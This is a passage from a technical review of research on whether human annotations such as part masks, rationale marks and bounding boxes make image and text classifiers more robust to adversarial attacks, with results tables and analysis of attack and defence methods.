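Without adversarial training, the part model had zero adversarial accuracy. It had learned to recognise parts that people chose, and its classifier received only masks of those parts, but the attacker could still change the masks. This is direct evidence that human features alone are not enough to make a model robust.

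Parts appear to add 1.5 points of adversarial accuracy with PGD training and 16.4 with TRADES, but the difference comes mainly from how the researchers chose the models to compare. For PGD training, they tried nine values of c and reported a part model whose adversarial accuracy was close to ResNet-50's, so most of the benefit had to appear as clean accuracy. For TRADES, they matched the models on clean accuracy, so the benefit appears as adversarial accuracy.

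The TRADES comparison is also made at a setting where ResNet-50 loses a lot of robustness for a little clean accuracy. Raising β from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers its clean accuracy from 90.6% to 88.7% but raises its adversarial accuracy from 7.7% to 18.2%. The 16-point gain from parts is real, but it is measured against the 7.7% figure. The lead is smaller at lower clean accuracy. The bounding-box model leads by 11.5 points at about 85% clean accuracy (39.0% against 27.5%), and the downsampled model leads by 6.8 points at 83.4%. If clean accuracy doesn't matter, parts raise the highest adversarial accuracy by only about 2 points.

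The same pattern appeared on two other datasets. In a task of telling people from vehicles in street scenes, PGD training with parts raised clean accuracy from 79.5% to 94.2% and adversarial accuracy from 68.4% to 69.9%.

These evaluations are unusually careful. Two of the researchers, Carlini and Wagner, had earlier helped break the defences that relied on gradient masking, and the team designed attacks specifically for the segmenter. One attack increased the segmentation error as well as the classification error, but the more weight it gave to segmentation, the less often it fooled the model. Another first made the segmenter produce the parts of a different class, then started PGD from the resulting image. It lowered the downsampled model's accuracy to 44.0%, compared with 45.4% for plain PGD and 39.4% for AutoAttack. RayS, which uses no gradients, left accuracy at 71.0%, and none of these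 results suggests gradient masking.

### What the part labels contribute

The part models differ from ResNet-50 in both architecture and labels. To separate their effects, Sitawarin and colleagues used PGD to train part models without the segmentation term, so that the networks had the same architecture but no masks to learn from.

| Model, all with PGD training | Part labels | Clean accuracy | Adversarial accuracy |
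|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | No | 74.7% | 37.7% |
| Downsampled part model | No | 76.9% | 39.6% |
| Downsampled part model | Yes | 85.6% | 39.4% |
| Bounding-box part model | No | 78.1% | 39.9% |
| Bounding-box part model | Yes | 86.5% | 39.2% |

The labels raised clean accuracy by more than 8 points and slightly lowered adversarial accuracy. The small robustness gain over ResNet-50 came entirely from the architecture. Sitawarin and colleagues' claim that most of the improvement comes from the labels is therefore right only for clean accuracy. The labels probably contribute to the 16-point gain under TRADES, since a model with higher clean accuracy can give up some of it for robustness. But the comparison without labels covers only PGD training, so how much they contribute is unknown.

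The model also probably doesn't need to base its answer on the parts. In a two-headed version, the classifier takes the segmenter's internal features as input instead of its finished masks. This version reached 85.7% clean and 39.4% adversarial accuracy, both within a tenth of a point of the downsampled model. Reducing each mask to a single average, which discards the part's location, made no difference either. Learning to find parts evidently helps the network, but their arrangement seems to matter very little for classifying these 11 groups.

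Labels that are easier to produce keep much of the benefit. With masks of whole objects instead of parts, the downsampled model reached 83.5% clean accuracy at its best setting, so about three quarters of the gain from labels required only the object's outline. Boxes around the parts gave 84.1%, and the centre point of each part gave 82.6%. Adversarial accuracy stayed between 39% and 40% in all three cases. On PASCAL-Part, a much smaller dataset, replacing masks with boxes lowered clean accuracy by 11 points.

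The researchers also tried pseudo-labels, which are masks produced by a network instead of a person. They trained a segmenter on human masks for 2,000 images and used it to label the other 18,000. The resulting part model had 84.9% clean and 39.8% adversarial accuracy, almost the same as with 20,000 human masks. With only the 2,000 human masks, accuracy was 78.7% clean and 38.9% adversarial.

A stronger ordinary network recovers much of the clean accuracy without masks. EfficientNet-B4, similar in size to ResNet-50, reached 83.1% clean accuracy under PGD training, but its adversarial accuracy was 37.1%. Building the part model around EfficientNet-B4 still raised these figures to 88.4% and 41.4%.

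Part labels also help against shortcuts. When Sitawarin and colleagues pasted objects onto backgrounds from other classes, part models with ordinary training classified 65.1% of the images correctly, compared with 58.6% for ResNet-50. But AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of part models trained this way to zero, so this is another case where resisting shortcuts doesn't make a model resistant to attacks.

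### Rules about which parts connect

Li, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Recognizing Object by Components with Human Prior Knowledge Enhances Adversarial Robustness*, used human knowledge at the classification step too. Their model, ROCK, has a segmenter but no learned classifier. It is based on a psychological theory that people recognise objects by dividing them into major parts and noting how the parts fit together. People write rules for each category, for example that a bird's head touches its torso.

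For each category, ROCK looks only at that category's parts and keeps the largest connected patch of each one. It then checks which pairs of patches touch and computes a score:

$$S_c=\frac{\sum_r N_r\,m_r\,P_r}{\sum_r N_r}$$

For each rule r, m is 1 if the two parts touch and 0 otherwise. P is the sum of the segmenter's confidence over all pixels of both parts, and N is how often the connection occurs in the training images. The classifier chooses the category with the highest score.

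Suppose the bird category has two rules: the head touches the torso, which holds in 90 training images, and the torso touches a leg, which holds in 60. In an attacked photograph, the segmenter no longer finds the leg, but the head and torso still touch and cover 50 pixels with an average confidence of 0.8, so P is 40. The bird's score is 90 × 40 / 150 = 24. If the segmenter also finds a cat's head but no cat's torso next to it, the cat scores 0, and ROCK correctly classifies the photograph as a bird.

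On a ten-category dataset, with no adversarial training, ROCK had 23.3% accuracy under AutoAttack at a budget of 1/255, compared with 2.9% for ResNet-50. At 2/255, the figures were 5.7% and 0.0%. Both budgets are very small, and ROCK had lost almost all its accuracy by 2/255, a quarter of the usual 8/255.

Even this advantage is uncertain because of the touching rule. If the attacker opens a narrow gap between the head and torso, the bird's score drops from 24 to 0 at once. The gradient doesn't reflect this drop before the gap opens, so a gradient-based attack needs some substitute for the touching rule.

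Li and colleagues knew this and designed five adaptive attacks. Four target the segmenter, to change the parts it predicts into random ones, those of another image, background, or anything wrong. The fifth leaves out the touching rule and attacks the rest of the score. They reported the lowest accuracy among the five and used the gradient from the most effective one in AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks. This is a serious effort, but none of these gradients directly measures how close two parts are to separating.

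Li and colleagues, who include two of ROCK's developers, later raised the same objection in their paper on PartImageNet++, warning that the non-differentiable step could lead to an overestimate of robustness. In ROCK's ablations at 1/255, a model that labelled pixels by object had 14.4% accuracy under PGD, and one that labelled them by part and summed the confidences had 19.4%. Adding the touching rules raised accuracy to 27.5%, so the largest gain came from the component that is hardest to attack.

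The attacks that don't use the model's gradients don't show how robust ROCK is. SPSA, which estimates a gradient by querying the model many times, left ROCK with 52.3% accuracy at 8/255 and the ordinary networks with at most 10.8%. But the adaptive attacks had already cut ROCK to 8.6% at only 2/255, so SPSA is far too weak a test here.

With standard adversarial training, ROCK was only slightly more accurate than ResNet-50 under AutoAttack, at 26.8% against 25.4% with a perturbation size of 8/255. A stronger training recipe raised ROCK to 31.7% and ResNet-50 to 26.3%, although a larger ordinary network reached 28.8% with the same recipe.

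### Checking an answer against the parts in the image

A part detector can also check another classifier's output. *UnMask* (2020) describes a defence that leaves the classifier unchanged and runs a separate network to find parts. If the classifier labels an image "bird" but the detector finds wheels, a saddle and a frame, an attacker has probably altered the image.

The defence compares the detected parts with a list of the parts expected for the predicted class. It divides the number of parts that appear in both by the number that appear in either, a measure called Jaccard similarity. For example, if the list for "bicycle" is wheel, saddle, frame and handlebar, and the detector finds the first three, the similarity is 3/4. The similarity between those three parts and the list for "bird" is 0. When the similarity is too low, the defence flags the image and replaces the predicted class with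 the one whose list best matches the detected parts.

In its main example, UnMask detected 96.75% of attacks while wrongly flagging 9.66% of clean images. That false alarm rate would be a problem where attacks are rare. If 100 images in 10,000 were attacked, UnMask would catch about 97 of them but also flag about 956 clean ones, so roughly nine in ten alarms would be false. The example also used three classes that share few parts. Detection was worse when classes had more parts in common, as when an attack makes a classifier label a bus as a car, since both have doors, mirrors and headlights.

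The more basic problem is that the evaluation assumed the attacker knew the classifier but not the defence. Sitawarin and colleagues point out that it included no adaptive attack. The attacker designed each perturbation to fool the classifier, not the part detector. UnMask's reported 31-point advantage over adversarial training therefore comes from an unfair comparison, because the attacks targeted the adversarially trained model directly.

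An adaptive attacker would run PGD on the classifier and the part detector together. *UnMask* argues that changing all of an object's parts at once is much harder than changing its label, but other experiments suggest that this is not always true. When Sitawarin and colleagues attacked the segmenter of a part model without adversarial training, the share of correctly labelled pixels fell below 10%. Even with adversarial training, successful attacks often kept the outlines of the parts but relabelled most of their pixels as parts of another class. UnMask's detector is a different network, so these results may not apply to it exactly, but it had no adversarial training to protect it.

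### Features that small changes cannot alter

Human-defined features can be robust by design if they are simple enough. In *Robust Classification using Robust Feature Augmentation*, Eykholt, Gupta and colleagues (2019) asked people for general knowledge about a task instead of annotations on each image. On American roads, for example, a stop sign is red and has eight sides. One function finds a sign's main colour, another finds its shape, and each gives a list of possible labels. "Red" might allow "stop" and "do not enter", while "octagon" allows only "stop". The classifier answers with the label on both lists.

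If no allowed perturbation changes the output of the colour function, none can change anything computed from that output alone. The same holds for any combination of such functions, so the designer only needs to make each simple function robust, not the whole classifier.

Another of their features is binarization, which rounds each pixel to 0 or 1. In MNIST images, about 82% of pixels are close to 0 and 8% are close to 1. If an attacker raises a background pixel from 0.05 to 0.35, it still rounds to 0, so the attack on that pixel has no effect. Binarization raised an ordinary classifier's adversarial accuracy from 0% to 74.64% without adversarial training. Combined with adversarial training, it gave 87.13% at a budget of 0.35, compared with 34.88% for adversarial training alone.

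Rounding is much less suited to photographs, whose pixels take values across the whole range. It would destroy detail and leave many pixels close enough to the threshold to flip. A sign's average colour is more promising, because it can't change by more than ε if no pixel does, although the attacker may still affect which pixels the system takes to be the sign. Eykholt and colleagues report that a colour extractor stopped more than 90% of attacks that tried to change a traffic sign into one of a different colour. It could not stop an attack that turns one red sign into another.

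A beak is as meaningful to people as a colour, but no simple formula can detect one in an image. A neural network has to do that, and small changes to the pixels can alter the network's output.

### Part labels for all of ImageNet

Earlier part-based models worked with at most 125 categories because few datasets had part masks. Li and colleagues made the PartImageNet++ dataset to remove that limit, and used it to train the multi-scale part-supervised model (MPM), a classifier for all 1,000 ImageNet categories. They published the first version of this work in 2024 and an extended one in January 2026.

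Most of the training images have only pseudo-labels, which come from a segmenter trained on the human masks. Each training image's category is known, so Li and colleagues excluded parts that belong to other categories, such as a radio's button in a photograph of a cat. This filter raised the segmenter's average precision, a measure of how well its masks match human ones, from 37.2 to 40.7 out of 100.

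MPM is a ResNet-50 with small extra layers attached to its last three stages. These layers use each stage's features to predict part masks on grids of 7 × 7, 14 × 14 and 28 × 28. The loss adds the average error of these masks to the classification error. The extra layers have about 4.5 million parameters and serve only to shape the network's features during training. Li and colleagues then remove them, leaving an ordinary ResNet-50 that runs at its usual speed and does not output part masks. This design is consistent with the two-headed result on Part-ImageNet, where basing the classification on finished masks gave no advantage.

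They trained MPM and a baseline in the same way, with PGD at an l-infinity budget of 4/255, and tested both on 10,000 validation images with AutoAttack.

| Test | Baseline | MPM |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 67.1% | 67.8% |
| l-infinity, 4/255 | 38.1% | 39.1% |
| l-infinity, 8/255 | 12.6% | 13.6% |
| l1, budget 75 | 5.0% | 6.2% |
| l2, budget 2 | 21.6% | 24.3% |
| Mean of the four attacks | 19.3% | 20.8% |

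The l1 norm adds up the absolute changes to all the pixel values. MPM did better in every test, but the gains were small. The largest was against l2 attacks, which its training did not include. With 10,000 images, an accuracy near 38% has a margin of error of about one point, although testing both models on the same images makes the difference between them more certain. Li and colleagues give one figure per model, so it is unclear how much the results would vary between training runs.

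Several variants did worse than the baseline. Training on the human masks alone, without pseudo-labels, lowered adversarial accuracy at 4/255 to 33.0%, perhaps because the network overfitted to the annotated images. Predicting masks from only the last stage gave 36.9%, predicting them from the last two gave 37.1%, and using masks of whole objects gave 37.3%. A two-stage model like Sitawarin and colleagues' reached 38.7% but had 60.9 million parameters. Part supervision therefore helped only in particular designs. Li and colleagues compared these designs on the same ImageNet validation images they used for the main result, so choosing the best one may slightly favour MPM.

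They also tested whether MPM makes the same mistakes as people on distorted images. Their main measure, error consistency, corrects for the agreement expected by chance. If a person and a model are each right on 90% of images, they will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of them even if their mistakes are unrelated. A score of 0 means agreement no better than chance. Part supervision alone raised error consistency from 0.195 to 0.204, adversarial training alone raised it to 0.252, and both together raised it to 0.261. Li and colleagues take this as support for the idea that part-based reasoning reflects human vision. But the effect of part supervision is tiny, and most of the change comes from adversarial training, which uses no part labels.

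### Why the gains are smaller on ImageNet

The drop from 16 points on Part-ImageNet to 1 point on ImageNet exaggerates the effect of scale, because the 16 points come from a TRADES comparison at matched clean accuracy. The table includes only models trained with PGD, and each cell gives accuracy without part supervision, then with it. The first two rows come from Sitawarin and colleagues, and the other two from Li and colleagues, who also tested a version of their method on a 200-category subset of ImageNet.

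| Training images | Classes | Budget | Clean accuracy | Adversarial accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 11 | 8/255 | 74.7% to 85.6% | 37.7% to 39.4% |
| 40,000 | 11 | 8/255 | 77.7% to 87.1% | 41.9% to 44.5% |
| 100,000 | 200 | 4/255 | 67.9% to 69.0% | 48.0% to 48.9% |
| 1.3 million | 1,000 | 4/255 | 67.1% to 67.8% | 38.1% to 39.1% |

The gain in adversarial accuracy was small throughout, between 0.9 and 2.6 points. The gain in clean accuracy fell from about 10 points to about 1 on the larger datasets. The rows differ in dataset size, budget, architecture and number of classes, so it's unclear which of these caused the drop.

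One likely reason is that the baselines on the small dataset were weak. Adversarial training lowered ResNet-50's clean accuracy on Part-ImageNet by 18 points, and a different ordinary network avoided much of that loss. Masks show where the object is and what belongs to it, but a network can probably learn much of this from the category labels when it has a million images instead of a small dataset. However, doubling the small dataset from 20,000 to 40,000 images did not shrink the robustness gain, so more data alone may not be the explanation.

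Changes to the training recipe can also help as much as part annotation. Li and colleagues' improved recipe gave their baseline a mean of 19.3% over the four attacks, 2.2 points above the best earlier ResNet-50 they tested, and part supervision then added 1.5 points. If they had compared MPM only with the earlier networks, the gain would have looked more than twice as large, although most of it would not have come from part supervision.

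The pseudo-labels are another limit, because they add no new human judgement and the segmenter makes many mistakes. The categories are also harder to tell apart by their parts. Wings help to distinguish birds from quadrupeds, but two breeds of dog have the same parts.

Comparisons between part-based models need the same care. On the 11 groups of Part-ImageNet, a version of MPM trained at 8/255 reached 91.4% clean and 43.7% adversarial accuracy, compared with 85.6% and 39.4% for Sitawarin and colleagues' downsampled model. Li and colleagues caution that these results are not directly comparable because the models learned from different data. MPM had trained on all of ImageNet, and the comparison doesn't include an ordinary network with the same training, so it doesn't show how much of the difference is due to parts.

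## Attacks outside and inside the marked region

A mask records where an object is but not which of the patterns there a classifier should use, so a perfectly accurate mask can still fail as a defence. For example, the same pixels of a cat's fur contain both a broad colour, which a small perturbation barely changes, and a fine texture, which it can change completely.

A marked region can contain both features that an attacker can easily alter and features that are harder to alter. Suppose two pixels lie on the animal, with values measured from a neutral grey. Their average is 0.2 in cats and −0.2 in dogs. The first is also brighter than the second by 0.05 in cats and darker by 0.05 in dogs. Either the average or the difference predicts the label perfectly. An attacker who can change each pixel by up to 0.1 can move the average by 0.1, which doesn't change its sign, but can move the difference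 by 0.2, which reverses it. A person who marks the animal marks both pixels, so a model that stays inside the mask may use either feature. The easily altered predictive features that Ilyas and colleagues found can therefore remain inside a correct mask.

### When a mask helps a linear classifier

For a linear classifier, one can work out exactly what a mask does to robustness. Let the score be s = Σwᵢxᵢ, with pixel values again measured from a neutral grey, and let a positive score mean "cat". As in the three-pixel example, an attacker with an l-infinity budget of ε can lower the score by at most ε times the sum of the absolute weights. The label flips when that amount equals the score, so the smallest attack that works has size

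$$\varepsilon^*=\frac{s}{\sum_i|w_i|}$$

If an image has 100 pixels, each with a weight of ±0.1, and a score of 0.25, the absolute weights add up to 10, so ε* is 0.025, or about 6 grey levels out of 255. Suppose a person then marks 40 pixels as the object, and training sets the other 60 weights to zero without changing the 40. The absolute weights now add up to 4, and the new ε* depends on how much of the original score came from the object.

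| Score from the object | Score from the background | Threshold before masking | Threshold after masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.025 | 0.0375 |
| 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.025 | 0.0125 |

In the last row, the mask is right about where the cat is, and using it halves the change an attacker needs.

Write s_O and W_O for the object's part of the score and its total absolute weight, and s_B and W_B for the background's. Masking raises the threshold exactly when

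$$\frac{s_O}{W_O}>\frac{s_O+s_B}{W_O+W_B},\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad\frac{s_O}{W_O}>\frac{s_B}{W_B}$$

The marked pixels must carry more evidence per unit of weight than the unmarked ones. Scaling up the remaining weights doesn't help, because the score and the sum of the weights grow by the same factor.

Against an l2 attack, the object must supply more of the score for masking to help. The threshold is the score divided by the Euclidean length of the weights. That length is 1 for the whole image and about 0.63 for the 40 object pixels, so masking lowers the threshold unless the object supplies at least 0.158 of the score. Even in the top row, the threshold falls slightly, from 0.25 to 0.237. Spreading evidence over many pixels helps against l2 attacks, and masking reduces that spread.

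Backgrounds can be more robust evidence than the marked region. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) analyses adversarial training on data that contain shortcuts. It finds that l-infinity adversarial training makes a model rely on shortcuts only when they have a larger scale than the real features, a condition that resembles the last row of the table. In the paper's setting, adversarial training with l1 or l2 budgets increased this reliance whatever their scale. In tests on five benchmarks, twenty adversarially trained models relied on backgrounds more than ordinary models did. Annotations could therefore correct a side effect of adversarial training, but they might reduce adversarial accuracy.

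Little of this arithmetic holds exactly for a deep network. The gradient changes as the attacker alters the image, so dividing the score by the sum of the absolute gradients gives only a rough estimate of the threshold, and gradient masking can make that estimate far too high. The score also can't be divided into fixed shares for the object and the background, because each layer combines pixels from both regions. The example kept the object's weights fixed, but training with a mask changes how the network uses the object, and the new features could be better or worse. People supply masks only for the training images, so at test time the network has to locate the object without one, and an attacker can interfere with that too. The condition is still a reason to doubt that removing the background necessarily helps.

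### Distracting sentences

Masking is most likely to work against an attacker who can't change the marked region. In the 100-pixel example, an attacker confined to the background needs a budget of about 0.042 before masking (0.25 divided by the background's total weight of 6), and no budget is enough afterwards. Heo and colleagues aim for the same result in deep networks by training them against perturbations of irrelevant pixels.

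Text allows a clean test of this case, because an attacker can insert a misleading sentence without altering any of the words that people marked. Two studies from 2022 used versions of Jia and Liang's 2017 attack, which turns the question into a distracting statement. For the claim "FC Bayern Munich was founded in 2000", the attack swaps the names and numbers for similar ones and inserts "DYNAMO Leverkusen Cologne was founded in 1998" into the passage, which doesn't change the correct answer.

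Both studies used rationale models, in which an extractor network selects words or sentences from the passage and a predictor network answers from that selection alone. If the extractor leaves out the inserted sentence, the attack never reaches the predictor. Researchers can train the extractor on words that people marked as evidence, which is the text equivalent of training an image classifier on masks.

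*Learning to Ignore Adversarial Attacks* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) compares several ways of training such models on top of BERT and RoBERTa, two standard language models. It uses two datasets in which people have marked the important text. In MultiRC, the task is to judge whether an answer to a question about a passage is right, and in FEVER, it is to judge whether a passage supports a claim. The table gives accuracy under attack.

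| Training | MultiRC, BERT | FEVER, BERT | MultiRC, RoBERTa | FEVER, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only, no extractor | 62.6% | 78.9% | 76.5% | 83.0% |
| Extractor trained on human marks | 64.4% | 76.7% | 74.9% | 85.7% |
| Attacked examples, no extractor | 61.6% | 84.8% | 82.9% | 92.7% |
| Attacked examples, extractor trained to drop inserted words | 66.2% | 87.7% | 85.1% | 93.4% |
| Attacked examples, extractor trained on human marks | 69.4% | 87.5% | 82.5% | 93.4% |

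Human marks alone made almost no difference to accuracy, which rose in two cases and fell in two, for an average gain of 0.2 points over ordinary training. This is because the extractor trained on them selected only 8% to 18% of the original words but 60% to 92% of the inserted ones. People mark the words that bear on the question, and the attacker writes a sentence that resembles the question. The marks were presumably correct for nearly every training passage, but the extractor probably learned to select something like "words similar to the question", and the inserted sentence fits that description very well.

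Training the extractor to drop inserted words worked much better. It beat ordinary training on attacked examples in every case, by 2.4 points on average when a third dataset, SQuAD, is included. It also needs no human judgement, because the position of each inserted sentence is already known. Using human marks as the target instead gained another 3.2 points in one case, lost 2.6 in another and made almost no difference in the other two.

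Some of the losses occurred because the extractor left out too much. In one story, five friends come to Susan's party and she sends each a thank-you card. The extractor trained on human marks correctly dropped the inserted sentence but also dropped the number of friends, which the predictor needed to determine that Susan had sent five cards. Zhang and colleagues also caution that they trained and tested on only one type of attack, and that their best defence depends on knowing what the attack looks like.

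Chen, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?*, mostly tested models trained without attacks. They trained one extractor on the task labels alone, with a limit on how much text it could select, and a second version of it on human marks. They inserted the attack sentence at the start or end of the passage and averaged the results.

| Model | FEVER, clean | FEVER, attacked | MultiRC, clean | MultiRC, attacked |
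|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extractor | 90.7% | 77.9% | 70.7% | 63.0% |
| Extractor without human marks | 87.8% | 82.6% | 65.4% | 63.6% |
| Extractor with human marks | 90.2% | 81.4% | 68.7% | 63.7% |

On FEVER, adding an extractor reduced the accuracy lost under attack from 12.8 points to 5.2. With human marks, the loss rose to 8.8 points. Chen and colleagues stress this larger drop, but it overstates the harm from the marks, because most of the increase comes from higher clean accuracy. Accuracy under attack was 1.2 points lower with human marks on FEVER and 0.1 points higher on MultiRC. The marks improved clean accuracy and had almost no effect on accuracy under attack, much like the part labels in Sitawarin and colleagues' PGD-trained models.

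When the attack sentence stood at the start of a FEVER passage, training on human marks raised the share of passages in which the extractor chose the right evidence from 66% to 88%, but it also raised the share in which the extractor chose the attack sentence from 56% to 88%. Measuring only whether the model finds the evidence people marked would have shown a large improvement and missed the increase in attack sentences chosen.

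Chen and colleagues gained more robustness by inserting two random Wikipedia sentences into each training passage and penalising the extractor for selecting them. Accuracy under attack on FEVER rose from 82.6% to 87.0% without human marks and from 81.4% to 86.1% with them. Unlike the attack sentences, the random sentences were unrelated to the passage, so the gain did not come just from training on examples like the attack.

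Extractors without human marks were also vulnerable to some attacks. On SQuAD, where models must find the answer to a question in a passage, the score fell from 77.1 to 72.1 when the attack sentence came last, but to 40.9 when it came first. On hotel reviews rated for cleanliness, attack sentences such as "My car is dirty" lowered the extractor model's accuracy from 94.0% to 59.3%, which was worse than the model with no extractor (79.3%). The extractor tended to select words relevant to cleanliness even when they didn't describe the hotel. It selected the adjective in the attack sentence 98.5% of the time when it was "dirty" or "clean", and 50% of the time when it was "old" or "new".

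All of these attacks leave the evidence unchanged. Chen and colleagues excluded attacks that edit the existing text, because an extractor can only ignore text. They also excluded strong gradient-based attacks, which they expected "would probably break all models". The text results therefore cover only attackers who are confined to the unmarked region and don't know the particular model, and even against them the human marks helped little. *Adversarial Attack for Explanation Robustness of Rationalization Models* (2024) describes a more targeted attack, which searches for words to insert that change what the extractor selects but not the answer. Training on human marks did not prevent this attack either.

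### Marked words on new kinds of text

Marked words do help with some changes in the text that no attacker has made. In *Practical Benefits of Feature Feedback Under Distribution Shift*, Katakkar, Yoo and colleagues (2021) trained models to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative, using 1,200 reviews in which people had marked the phrases that showed this. They then tested the models on other kinds of text, such as product and restaurant reviews. They report gains of about 6 points on both Amazon and Yelp reviews, even with only a quarter of the training reviews marked.

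The gains varied somewhat by model and dataset. With a quarter of the reviews marked, BERT gained 7.2 points on Amazon but only 0.1 on Yelp, while ELECTRA, another language model, gained 6.2 and 5.5. A different training method, in which the model classifies only the extracted words, raised ELECTRA's accuracy on Yelp from 79.0% to 94.7%.

The same methods gave no overall benefit on natural language inference, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. BERT performed about the same with or without marks, and ELECTRA's score on one outside test fell from 86.5 to 81.9. Katakkar and colleagues suggest this is because people had marked about 80% of the distinct words in the inference data at least once, compared with about 21% in the film reviews. A word like "amazing" indicates a positive review in almost any context, but "drinking water" can support opposite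 conclusions depending on the other sentence, so marking it gives the model very little information.

This is the problem of place and feature again, in a setting where people can see it. Inference depends on a relation between two sentences, which highlighting can't mark. This explanation is tentative, though, because the two tasks differ in many other ways. Katakkar and colleagues also note that another group improved results on inference by using human explanations to guide a model's attention.

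### Patches beside the object

An adversarial patch, a small region of an image in which the attacker can set the pixels to any values, is the closest equivalent to an inserted sentence in text. *Adversarial Patch* (2017) describes patches that an attacker can print and place anywhere in a camera's view to make a classifier output a class of the attacker's choice.

In *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection*, Saha, Subramanya and colleagues (2019) studied patches that don't touch the object. They attacked YOLOv2, a detector that draws a box around each object it finds and labels it. For each object category, they computed one patch to make the detector miss objects of that category in new images. The patch sat in the top left corner and covered less than 6% of the image, and they tested only images where it did not overlap any object of that category. Plain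 white and random-noise patches had no effect, so covering the corner did not by itself make the detector miss objects.

Their defence resembles the gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues but acts on a middle layer of the network. For each detection, they add up the absolute derivatives of its score at each location (i, j) in that layer, giving β, and train the network to lower

$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_{(i,j)\in B}\frac{\beta_{ij}}{\sum_{k,l}\beta_{kl}}$$

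where B is the detected box. The detector learns where to put its boxes from boxes that people drew, so the human judgement enters indirectly. The table gives mean average precision, a score out of 100 for finding and naming objects, averaged over 20 categories. The attackers computed new patches for each defended model.

| Detector | Clean images | With the corner patch |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary YOLOv2 | 76.9 | 56.2 |
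| Middle-layer gradient penalty | 76.1 | 64.8 |
| Penalty on gradients at the pixels | 65.8 | 49.0 |
| Training with objects pasted into other scenes | 65.7 | 60.4 |
| Later layers with a narrower view | 59.6 | 59.6 |
| Adversarial training on patches (short version) | 70.5 | 50.5 |

The middle-layer penalty nearly halved the damage and lowered the score on clean images by less than one point, which is the best result for box annotations in this kind of test. The gain depends heavily on where the penalty acts, since penalising gradients at the pixels made the detector perform worse than it did with no defence. The patch did not lower the score of the detector with a narrower view, apparently because information from the corner hardly affected its decisions about distant objects. However, this detector scored 17 points lower on clean images, which shows how much YOLOv2 normally gains from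 the surroundings.

Saha and colleagues also show why adaptive attacks matter. Blurring the attacked images raised the score from 56.2 to 71.5, higher than any defence in the table. When they computed the patches to account for the blur, the score fell to 53.3.

### When the attacker moves onto the object

The researchers restricted the patch to a corner, but a real attacker may place it elsewhere. Work on patch defences usually assumes that the attacker can choose the location. *PatchGuard* (2020) allows any location, "even over the salient object", and *Concept-Based Masking* (2025) also lets the attacker put the patch anywhere.

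The middle-layer penalty would not be expected to help against a patch on the object, and it could make the detector more vulnerable to one. Like the neural harmonizer, it controls where the detector is sensitive but not how sensitive it is, because the formula divides by the total sensitivity. If the sensitivities add up to 3 inside the marked region and 3 outside, the share inside is 0.5. Tripling the sensitivity inside raises the share to 0.75 without making the surroundings less influential. Saha and colleagues' results suggest that the surroundings did become less influential in practice, but they did not test patches on the objects, so the penalty's effect on those attacks is unknown.

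Attacks on ordinary classifiers give some idea of how much an attacker could do by changing only the object. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks in Pixel Space*, separated 500 CIFAR-10 images into object and background and let an attacker change one, three or five pixels by any amount. The attack, which used no gradients, started with random changes, then repeatedly combined them and kept those that most lowered the network's confidence in the right class. The table shows how often it succeeded.

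| Network and pixels changed | Whole image | Object only | Background only |
|---|---|---|---|
| AllConv, 1 pixel | 12.8% | 11.8% | 6.2% |
| AllConv, 3 pixels | 47.0% | 40.2% | 19.4% |
| NiN, 1 pixel | 21.0% | 19.2% | 9.8% |
| NiN, 3 pixels | 67.8% | 59.8% | 35.6% |
| VGG-16, 1 pixel | 43.4% | 41.6% | 18.2% |
| VGG-16, 3 pixels | 88.4% | 79.6% | 51.4% |

Attacks were almost as successful when they could not change the background. If training had made VGG-16 ignore the background without changing its response to the object, changing one pixel would still have fooled it on 41.6% of the images, down from 43.4%. The gap between attacks on the object and attacks on the background may partly reflect size, because the object fills much of the frame in many CIFAR-10 images and so gives the attacker more pixels to choose from.

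Attackers who are allowed to change many pixels can also succeed by changing only the background. *Towards Visual Distortion in Black-Box Attacks* (2020) reports attacks on three ImageNet networks that changed only pixels outside the object's bounding box and used only the networks' outputs. They succeeded on 90.1%, 93.8% and 94.7% of images, but needed about 3,100 to 4,300 queries on average, more than attacks on the whole image. In *Localized Adversarial Training for Increased Accuracy and Robustness in Image Classification* (2019), PGD outside the box cut a classifier's average confidence in the right class from 0.71 to 0.0002. That test used few images, and some of the boxes didn't cover the whole object, so the attack could change parts of it.

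An attack on an ordinary classifier can therefore succeed by changing either region alone. Defending only the background helps if the attacker can't alter the object, as might happen with a sticker on a wall beside a road. Backgrounds also matter because people pay less attention to them, so an attacker can make larger changes there without arousing suspicion (*Towards Robustness against Unsuspicious Adversarial Examples*, 2020). But an attacker who edits the image file directly can change any pixel, and small changes to the object may also go unnoticed.

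A direct test of annotation-trained classifiers would run the same adaptive attack on the whole image, only inside the mask and only outside it, then repeat all three attacks on a control model trained without masks. If the annotations had only made the classifier resistant to changes in the background, its accuracy would be higher than the control's under the outside attack and about the same under the other two.

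## People judging attacked images and model explanations

Masks and click maps record which parts of an unaltered photograph matter to people. People can also judge images that an attack has changed, without having to say which features matter. They can label these images for training, and check a classifier's answers once it is in use.

### Asking whether an attacked image still shows the same object

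Adversarial training assumes that a small perturbation never changes what an image shows. A larger perturbation may make a picture of a cat look like a dog, and a network that learns to classify it as a cat learns something false. To check for this, Woods, Chen and Teuscher (2019), in *Adversarial Explanations for Understanding Image Classification Decisions and Improved Neural Network Robustness*, had two annotators compare CIFAR-10 images with attacked versions and mark each attacked version as "unchanged", "unsure" or "no longer the original class".

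Asking people whether an attack has changed an image is only informative if the network is already fairly robust. Attacks on an ordinary classifier look like faint static, so people would nearly always answer "unchanged". Woods and colleagues therefore first trained a network with a penalty on the input gradient of a randomly chosen class score, similar to the whole-image penalty that Ross and Doshi-Velez tested. An attack must make larger changes to fool such a network, and some of these changes add recognisable features of another class. For the annotation task, the attack had to make the network assign a wrong class a probability more than 0.5 above that of any other class.

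Woods and colleagues then added the images that annotators marked "unchanged" to the training data, with their original labels, and trained a new network from scratch. They did not use the images that received the other two answers.

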